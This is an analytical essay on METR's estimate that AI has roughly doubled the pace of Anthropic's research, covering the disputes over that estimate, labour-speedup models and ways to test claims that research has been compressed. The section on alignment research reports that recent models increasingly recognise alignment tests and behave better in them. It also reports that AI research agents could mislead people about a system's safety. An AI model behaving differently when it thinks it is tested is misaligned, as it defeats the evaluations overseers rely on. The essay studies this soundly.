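In *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier slope, the earlier slope was about 15 points a year. Anthropic's models would then have gained as much in one year as they used to gain in nearly two.

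Comparing slopes makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down. A steady rise on the index has roughly matched exponential growth in the length of the tasks AI can complete, so even a straight line means rapid growth, and a steeper one means a higher growth rate. But the spacing of the scale still depends on the fitting procedure's difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks. If it places them higher, the newest models, which are the ones that solve them, move up too, and the recent slope gets steeper.

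### How much the pace increased

METR reports several estimates, which differ by more than the main confidence interval suggests.

| Estimate | Pace relative to before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI, other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| AECI, including models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

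The interval of 1.5x to 2.8x covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed difficulty of the tasks. Different assumptions about difficulty give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and Brinsa reports that METR found most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The benchmark data alone therefore don't rule out that the pace has hardly changed.

METR offers two explanations for the 1.4x figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make its recent progress look faster than it was. That would support the lower estimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its models' scores are a poor guide to its progress and the higher estimate is more plausible.

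METR's overall judgment of about 2x compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR based it on the redacted evidence as well as AECI, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. This is a broader claim than METR's estimate, which covers well-specified tasks. METR considers the link to wider real-world ability uncertain.

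Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier Anthropic system card put the acceleration at about 1.7x, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9x. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The results from public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared and otherwise little change of pace. The internal models make that interpretation less plausible, but outsiders can't test them.

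### How METR arrived at 80%

A faster pace could come from AI, from more computing power, from more or better staff, or from a new training technique that would have worked just as well without AI's help. METR is confident in ruling out one of these causes, faster growth in the computing power used for training. Anthropic was already increasing that computing power before October 2025.

METR relied on judgment to assess the other causes. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when the pace first increased in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the increase by October 2026, perhaps 80%. If the pace doubled, an 80% share would mean that AI alone raised it to 1.8x the old rate. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive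 evidence.

Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed to the pace of development. In the interviews that METR could publish, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and a third favored an explanation that the assessment describes only as a "redacted non-AI factor". Of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring.

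The first researcher's account describes a way AI could speed up progress, but more experiments don't necessarily produce more useful results, and the account can't be turned into a percentage. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version, writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI. Readers therefore have to take the 80% largely on trust, though they can use a published graph to roughly check the claim that progress sped up.

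The acceleration METR describes comes mainly from people working with AI, because AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

### Anthropic's statement in August

Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had given a lower figure. It reported that AI had significantly sped up research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version that METR read was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above 2.

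METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". That seems right, because the public wording made a borderline result sound clear. Reasonable methods give answers from 1.1x to 2.9x, a range too wide to distinguish 1.97x from 2.03x.

The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

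Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" and METR's "about 2x" could also both be true because they describe different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes Anthropic as comparing the speed of its research with how fast the same work would go without AI. METR's 2x compares two periods and includes every cause of the change. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, for example, its own contribution is 1.8x, which is below 2.

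Cotra concludes from METR's figures that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The conclusion is reasonable but depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with a trend over 19 months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's models had once sustained a gain of 17 points a year instead of 15, a current rate of 29 would be 1.7 times as fast. On the other hand, AI was already helping researchers in 2025, so the baseline may include some of the effect of that help, which it is supposed to exclude.

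### From labour to pace and back

A doubled pace would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. The model that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses can be written as

$$P = s L^{a} + (1 - s)$$

where $P$ is the overall pace compared with before, $L$ is the labour speedup, $a$ is the weight of labour, and $s$ is the share of ordinary progress that comes from better research rather than from training on more computing power. With Greenblatt's values of 0.55 for $a$ and about two thirds for $s$, a labour speedup of 4x gives

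$$P = \tfrac{2}{3} \times 4^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.76$$

Cotra starts from the doubled pace and works backwards. The first step concerns improvements that let a company get more capability from the same computing power, which Anthropic has called *compute multipliers*. A multiplier of 2 is worth as much as twice the hardware. If hardware is growing no faster than before, multipliers must provide all the extra progress. They must arrive 2.5 times as fast if they normally provide two thirds of progress, and 3 times as fast if they provide half. Cotra estimates 2.5x to 3x for this step, but widens the range to 2x to 3x because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

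The second step estimates the labour speedup from how much faster multipliers arrive. Cotra gives labour and computing power for experiments equal weight, so the labour speedup has to be the square of the multiplier speedup. If multipliers arrive 2 to 3 times as fast, the labour speedup is 4x to 9x. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour and multipliers arriving 2.5 times as fast, the labour speedup is about 5.3x.

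Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Hiring and growth in computing power used to compensate for this, but neither has sped up to match. AI therefore has to provide a larger labour speedup today than it did when the acceleration began. Cotra puts this speedup at "maybe" 10x, but warns that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

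A hypothetical example shows how much the last step matters. Suppose that a year of progress at the old pace makes further progress 20% harder, and that growth in staff and computing power used to offset this exactly. If research now advances 2.5 times as fast, it gets harder by a factor of $1.2^{2.5}$ in a year, but growth in staff and computing power still offsets only a factor of 1.2. AI has to make up the remaining $1.2^{1.5}$. With equal weights, the labour speedup must grow by the square of this, or 1.73, from 6.25x to about 10.8x over the year. If each year at the old pace made progress 50% harder, the speedup would have to reach about 21x.

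### Does the match with the staff's 12x confirm it?

Cotra's 10x is close to the 12x that Anthropic staff reported for October, and Cotra writes that the two line up "surprisingly well". The match depends heavily on the weight Cotra gives to labour, so it supports the self-reports less than close agreement between two independent methods would.

Greenblatt considers any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. The table below shows the labour speedup needed for AI to increase the pace by various amounts, assuming that research normally provides two thirds of progress and that ideas do not get harder to find.

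| Pace due to AI | Labour weight 0.7 | Labour weight 0.5 | Labour weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 2.0x | 2.6x | 4.8x |
| 1.8x | 3.1x | 4.8x | 14x |
| 2x | 3.7x | 6.3x | 21x |
| 2.8x | 6.5x | 14x | 78x |

A doubled pace is consistent with a labour speedup anywhere from under 4x to over 20x. Even with the weight fixed at 0.5, the ends of METR's 95% interval (1.5x and 2.8x) imply speedups of about 3x and 14x. The range is so wide that a match with 12x is not surprising.

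The staff's figure of a 12x labour speedup predicts an overall pace of about 1.7x if labour has a weight of 0.3 and 4.1x if it has a weight of 0.7, so almost any substantial acceleration would have seemed to confirm it. Other labour estimates match METR's figures just as well. With Greenblatt's weights, the 2.5x labour speedup that Kwa inferred from Anthropic's merged code predicts an overall pace of about 1.4x, the same as the estimate METR got when it included models from all developers.

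The two measures also cover different periods. AECI measures models released over the whole year, and the work behind each model was done before its release. The 12x describes how staff felt in October, and most of their work from that month will show up only in later models.

A fairer test would use the figures that staff gave during the year, which were about 2x in the winter, 4x in March and 12x in October. Under Greenblatt's weights, these correspond to paces of 1.3x, 1.8x and 2.9x, with a simple average of 2x. Taken at face value, the reports fit METR's result very well. If staff overestimated by a factor of 1.5 each time, as developers did in METR's 2025 trial, the paces would be 1.1x, 1.5x and 2.4x. Their average of 1.7x is also well inside METR's interval, so the benchmark data are consistent both with accurate reports and with reports that are 50% too high.

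The 12x figure is weak evidence on its own. According to Brinsa, it came from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Staff were also estimating the effect on their own work, which can be much larger than the labour speedup across the whole company.

The assessment gives some support to a labour speedup of several times. If AI alone took the pace to 1.8x, researchers would need a speedup of about 3x even at the highest weight in the table. That is more than Greenblatt thought likely in April, though Anthropic's models have improved since then. This inference depends on the 80% figure, which is the part of METR's result that outsiders can least easily check.

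### Was it a jump or a lasting change?

A change in trend is hard to detect from one year of data. If Anthropic's models had kept gaining 15 points a year, but a new family of larger models had added a one-time gain of 14 points, the year's total would be 29 points. The pace would appear to have nearly doubled, but the next year's gain would be 15 points again.

Claude Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for such a jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the model might belong to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models, and that progress could slow again once computing power returned to trend. Anthropic might also have tuned its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores.

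METR says the newer unreleased models fit a lasting change better than a single jump. In dprkay's reworking of the graph, however, a jump combined with a smaller change in slope also fits well. With a jump at Mythos, the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the slope changes ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model. METR is confident that computing power did not cause the acceleration, but this may not settle the question, because dprkay thinks the statement could refer only to the change in slope and not to a jump.

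These alternatives lower the estimate but still show an acceleration. Dprkay thinks the pace was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2x. Because the data is so noisy, dprkay also thinks the pattern could be due to chance and happen to match what people already expected.

### A rival explanation from OpenAI's history

The most serious objection to the 80% figure comes from the blogger nostalgebraist, in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). On the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index, the best available models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. These models are trained through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to work through a problem before answering. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025,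 when their pace increased by a similar factor.

Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, which were not good enough at the time to cause it. Each company's pace has doubled only once. Nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may come from the same improvement in training, about a year later. This would also fit METR's lower estimate of 1.4x when it included other developers' models, and its warning that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

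METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Its 80% figure concerns what was keeping the pace high in October 2026. But by nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's models kept improving at the faster rate after 2024 without much help from agents. If so, a new training method can raise the pace for a long time, and Anthropic's sustained pace is not good evidence that AI is responsible. METR may have stronger reasons in the redacted material, but the public evidence is moderately good for a faster pace and weak for the claim that AI caused most of it.

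Other developers can serve as only a partial comparison group, because every company that develops leading models also uses them for its own research. If companies whose staff used AI more also accelerated more, AI would be a more likely cause of the acceleration, but METR examined only one company closely. The effects of hiring are also hard to separate from those of AI. Dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. If that growth has recently sped up, hiring could have contributed to the acceleration.

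### What the benchmarks leave out

AECI measures performance on tasks with clear goals and gradable answers, the kind on which AI had already done best in the experiments on research tasks. A company that improves twice as fast on these tasks may be improving more slowly at choosing experiments or interpreting ambiguous results. METR included this limit on its 2x figure in its conclusion, so the objection applies more to people who quote the figure as the pace of AI progress in general.

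Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which means new models get nearly everything right. When one model scores 98% and another 99%, a few questions have a large effect on the estimated gap between them. New benchmarks can separate the models again, but researchers design them in response to what models can already do, and dprkay suspects this may bias the index towards straight lines. The problem goes beyond Anthropic; two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's tests of public models under a title that describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

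METR also lists reasons why the true acceleration could be larger than it estimates, including that AI may be closer to automating research than it appears. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further in the coming year. Anthropic redacted the details of this analysis too, so outsiders cannot tell how closely METR examined possible bottlenecks such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

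### Whose forecasts changed

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one either. Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if faster research produces better AI, which then speeds up research again.

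Cotra writes that the assessment, taken at face value, suggests much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, including the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. Mowshowitz puts the measured acceleration several months ahead of that scenario's timeline and reports that the assessment led many people to shorten their forecasts.

Mowshowitz changed his forecasts only slightly, because he had already believed Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of rapid acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details.

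Nostalgebraist was not persuaded that AI caused the change. Mowshowitz was persuaded, but he also wants more of the evidence made public and supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

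## Which evidence should score a claim that research has been compressed

To claim that AI has compressed research is to claim that the work took, or will take, fewer calendar years than it would have without AI. The compression is the number of years without AI divided by the number with it, so a field that does eight years' work in two has a compression of 4x.

Faster tasks or more code do not establish that research has been compressed. A researcher whose coding takes a quarter of the time may still wait just as long for experiments. Even a real 4x labour speedup would make research less than 4x as fast, because computing power also limits the pace.

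The current pace of research can also differ from the compression over a whole period. Suppose research goes at its old rate for a year, twice that rate the next year and three times that rate the year after. At the end, staff could truthfully say that it was going three times as fast, but they would have done 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 years' work at the old rate in three years, a compression of 2x.

"Three times as fast" is ambiguous when the quantity being measured grows exponentially. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked forecasters how likely a "3X acceleration" was over some two-year period before 2029. It defined progress as growth in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in how well developers use it. If effective compute normally doubles every year, fitting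 six years' growth (a factor of 64) into two years means growing 8-fold a year. Someone who instead tripled the usual yearly factor of 2 would get 6-fold. Even with the study's definition, some forecasters' written reasons suggested that they had understood the question differently.

Someone who claims that AI has compressed research also needs evidence that AI caused the faster pace. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra describes it, requires only that AI be a plausible cause. That standard is sensible for a warning, which should come early, but too weak for a claim that compression has already happened.

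### Five views on which evidence to trust

When METR published its first trial in July 2025, it called for more experiments and doubted that simple staff surveys could show how much AI was speeding up research. That doubt was justified, since the developers in the trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. But experiments need people who will work without AI, and by METR's second trial many developers would not. METR expects such trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. The trials are also too short to test compression directly. Checking that AI had reduced a four-year research program to one year would require a comparison group to work without AI for four years.

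By May 2026 METR considered careful surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. They are cheap, and companies can run them internally. METR advised AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, survey enough people, and prioritize managers and productivity researchers over individual staff. It reasoned that managers and productivity researchers are closer to decisions about whether AI spending pays off, so their answers may be better grounded and less biased.

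But managers cannot see how their teams would have done without AI either. Suppose a team grows from 10 people to 15, gets a better model and delivers twice as much as the year before. If output rises in proportion to staff, the gain from AI is 2/1.5, or about 1.33x. If the new people were still learning the job and added nothing, it is 2x. The manager has to guess which is closer, and a manager who approved the spending on AI may favor the higher figure.

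METR would also like to survey the same people repeatedly and compare the gains they predict with the gains they later report. This would identify people whose answers are erratic, but not someone who predicts 2.5x, reports 2.5x a year later and is wrong both times.

Greenblatt of Redwood Research puts more trust in well-informed staff, at least for unreleased models. He wants companies to publish the views of named leaders, such as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, using a precise definition of the gain. He also thinks better measurements would change people's forecasts of when AI will automate research. He would expect it much sooner if the gain proved larger than he thought, and he guesses that some Anthropic staff would expect it later if the gain proved smaller than they thought.

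Informed people can be badly wrong too, which is a problem for this view. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was far below the acceleration METR estimated. Greenblatt works outside Anthropic, so its staff might do better. But the Anthropic researchers METR interviewed disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

Kwa prefers to estimate the labour speedup from how much more code researchers produce rather than how much faster they code. If AI makes coding 8 times as fast per hour and coding used to take half of researchers' time, Kwa's formula gives a speedup of 2.2x when code and other work are complements (an elasticity of 0.5) and 4.5x when they are substitutes (an elasticity of 2). If code output has risen 8-fold, the same elasticities give 2.75x and 2.91x. The estimate from output depends less on the elasticity because the amount of code people choose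 to write reflects how useful they find it. This is no longer true if they write code because it is fun or because their employer counts it.

Nate Rush does not think any single metric can show what is happening at this early stage. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They propose 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time and how much of a company's research budget goes on computing power, and argue that the metrics can make up for one another's weaknesses.

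This is sound advice for following a situation, but it doesn't settle a claim when the metrics disagree. If a survey shows 4x and finished work shows 1.2x, each side can choose the number it likes. Metrics that agree can also mislead, because they may share the same error. A staff survey, a manager's estimate and a language model's reading of transcripts all depend on a guess about how the work would have gone without AI. Adding a count of finished results to any one of them would provide more evidence than adding the other two.

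The best test of whether research has sped up is a measure of final output chosen in advance. Experiments, work records and interviews can then help determine how much of the change AI caused. Self-reports are most useful as an early sign, since a speedup in today's work may take months to show in results.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

| Evidence | What it measures | Likely error | Covers unreleased models? | Claim it can settle |
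|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | Time or results on chosen tasks | Too low if people withhold tasks that suit AI | Only if the company takes part | AI speeds up these tasks |
| Staff survey | Belief about speed or value | Usually too high | Yes | Staff think AI helps them |
| Managers and well-briefed staff | Judgment about a team or company | Unknown | Yes | None alone; suggests a rough labour speedup |
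| Transcript estimates | Guessed time saved in work with AI | Usually too high | Yes, from company records | None alone; gives a soft upper limit |
| Merged code | Quantity of code | Too high as a measure of research | Yes, from company records | Staff produce more code |
| Tests of AI alone | Tasks AI can complete | Too high for messy work; can miss help to people | Yes, with access | AI can do these tasks |
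| Public discoveries | New results in a field | Too low if companies keep results secret; too high if trivial results count | Only what companies disclose | The field publishes results faster |
| Capability index | Progress of a company's models | Either direction | Yes, with access | The models improve faster |

None of these is enough on its own to decide whether research has been compressed. The capability index comes closest for AI development because it measures what the research is meant to improve, but it does not identify the cause of any change.

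The errors can also go in the opposite direction from usual. Chan and colleagues point out that staff may underreport the gain if they get used to AI or stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does it. Tests of AI alone can overstate its usefulness even in ordinary programming. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

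### Counting discoveries

Most fields have no capability index, so another option is to count discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked in public records up to August for a change in slope around January 2026. It counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI, so it would also pick up unreported help from AI.

The clearest acceleration was in the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. The maintainers of cURL, a tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. Many were minor, but the number rated above low severity rose from 2 to 14. Across all software, disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while those that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10%. Exploitation can come months or years after disclosure, so the 10% figure may still rise.

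METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of progress in algorithms. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept improving by about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware. This surprised METR, since AI had beaten the best known results on several optimization problems. Perhaps people spend less on AI in these areas, or AI is less suited to these problems. AI companies may also be finding improvements and keeping them secret, so the lack of acceleration in public records cannot refute a claim that research has sped up inside a company.

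Mathematics had probably accelerated, but METR found it hard to judge by how much. Combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. METR does not treat these submissions as a count of discoveries.

Papers are a poor unit for measuring research. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that output per author had risen since November 2022, mostly because papers had more coauthors. If ten researchers write ten papers a year with two authors each, each researcher is named on two papers on average. With four authors per paper, the average rises to four, although the group still writes ten papers. Brand also found that papers did not seem to contain more results, counted as figures, tables and theorems.

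Most scientists rely on their peers to judge the quality of their work, and no single number measures it. METR notes that fields with such a number usually have problems whose solutions are easy to check. AI does best on these problems, so the fields that are easiest to score are likely to show more acceleration than the rest.

### Alignment research has no agreed index

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend and to find out whether they do. They have no agreed measure of progress comparable to AECI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains that such a measure would be hard to build because nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models with deliberately created flaws, and probes of a model's internal activity. They then have to judge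 how much the results reveal about the AI they care about.

A claim of faster alignment research therefore requires that scores on the proxies improve faster and that the proxies remain as informative as before. The second condition can fail without anyone noticing. METR describes a November 2026 study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, in which recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looked fake. Suppose an older model and a newer one both misbehave in 20% of real situations. The older model recognizes none of the alignment tests, while the newer one recognizes half of them and behaves well in those. Researchers would measure a drop from 20% to 10%, even though behavior in real situations had not improved.

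More research can even leave people worse informed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that AI research agents could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Their errors may be harder to spot than human ones, and a safety assessment may draw on so many of their studies that nobody notices how the studies depend on one another. Suppose three studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all three miss it is 0.8% if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 20% if they all rely on the same faulty probe. Counting the studies would suggest the same amount of progress in both cases.

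Some alignment problems have usable scores. In August 2026, Claude outperformed 28 human safety researchers at correcting known kinds of misaligned behavior. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which reports the comparison, cautions that its benchmarks and automated audits are only proxies for how models behave in use. The study did not test whether the corrections survive extensive further training on other tasks, and it checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. The result is good evidence that AI can speed up work on known, measurable failures, but much weaker evidence about finding failures that nobody has yet described.

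Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to compare safety research with *capabilities research*, which makes models more powerful. Companies could track how well AI performs on tasks from each, or run trials that compare people, AI, and people working with AI, though the trials would take much more effort. Companies could also sample AI-produced code and analyses and record how many have faults, how serious the faults are, and how long they take to find.

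The proposal that is easiest to carry out is to break staff surveys down by team. A comparison between teams may be more reliable than either team's answer. If safety staff report a 2x productivity gain, staff who train new models report 4x, and both overestimate by the same factor, the second group's gain is still twice the first's. The comparison fails if one group exaggerates more than the other, and it doesn't show how fast either field is advancing.

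There seems to be no dedicated survey of how much alignment researchers think they gain from AI. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues considered it unclear whether safety teams gained as much as others, and thought safety research might be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. The closest evidence is METR's survey, in which its staff reported low gains. But METR's staff mostly measure AI's abilities and risks, which is only part of safety research, and knowing the result of METR's first trial may have lowered the gains they reported.

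### Scoring a claim of 4x

Suppose an alignment team announces at the start of 2027 that AI will make its research four times faster that year. The claim becomes testable if, before the year's results are in, the team and an outside panel agree on a baseline, an output to measure, a judge and a result that would refute the claim. All the numbers below are hypothetical.

The baseline is 2021 to 2023, before AI contributed much to the work. The team produced 24 important results in those three years, or 8 a year. It has since hired people and gained computing power, and the panel estimates that these changes would have raised the rate to 12 a year without AI. A compression of 4x would therefore mean 48 results in 2027.

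The output has to matter to alignment, so papers, experiments and lines of code don't count. It could be a method that finds objectives another team has deliberately hidden in a model, or one that corrects a known failure without causing new ones. The method has to work on tests the alignment team has never seen, and other researchers have to be able to reproduce the result.

The panel consists of outside researchers whose pay does not depend on the verdict. They choose the hidden tests and judge old and new results together, with the dates removed, to apply the same standard to both. They will sometimes recognize the newer work, but this is better than letting the team grade itself. They also count as one result any that the team has split to raise its count.

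If the panel accepts $N$ results in 2027, the estimated compression is $N/12$. Counts this small vary by chance, so the panel also calculates an approximate 95% interval:

$$\frac{N}{12} \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/N + 1/24}}$$

The $1/N$ term accounts for chance variation in the new count, and the $1/24$ term for chance variation in the old one. The formula assumes that results arrive independently and treats the panel's adjustment for staff and computing power as exact. The panel will reject the claim if the whole interval lies below 4x, which happens at 27 results or fewer.

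At the end of the year the panel accepts 30 results. The estimate is 2.5x, with an interval from about 1.5x to 4.3x, so the claim narrowly survives. A year later, six of the new results have failed further checks that all 24 of the old ones passed. The remaining 24 new results give an estimate of 2x, with an interval from 1.1x to 3.5x, so the panel rejects the claim. The second look matters because faults in research can take a long time to appear, especially if AI makes them harder to spot.

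This test is better at refuting the claim than at confirming it. If the team had produced 48 results, the interval would have run from about 2.4x to 6.5x. That would be strong evidence that research had sped up, but it would not distinguish 4x from 3x or 6x. It also would not prove that AI was responsible, because the team might have found a better research method on its own. To help separate these explanations, the team could randomly assign an older AI model to some of its projects, as METR did in its pilot on fine-tuning. If those projects went just as well, the newer model's improvements over the older one would probably not explain the gain.

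The team might object that the easy results are gone and that without AI it would have produced only 6 in 2027, not 12, which would make 24 results a compression of 4x. The objection could be correct, since research problems often get harder. But the team should raise it when the panel sets the baseline, before anyone knows which figure would make the claim true.
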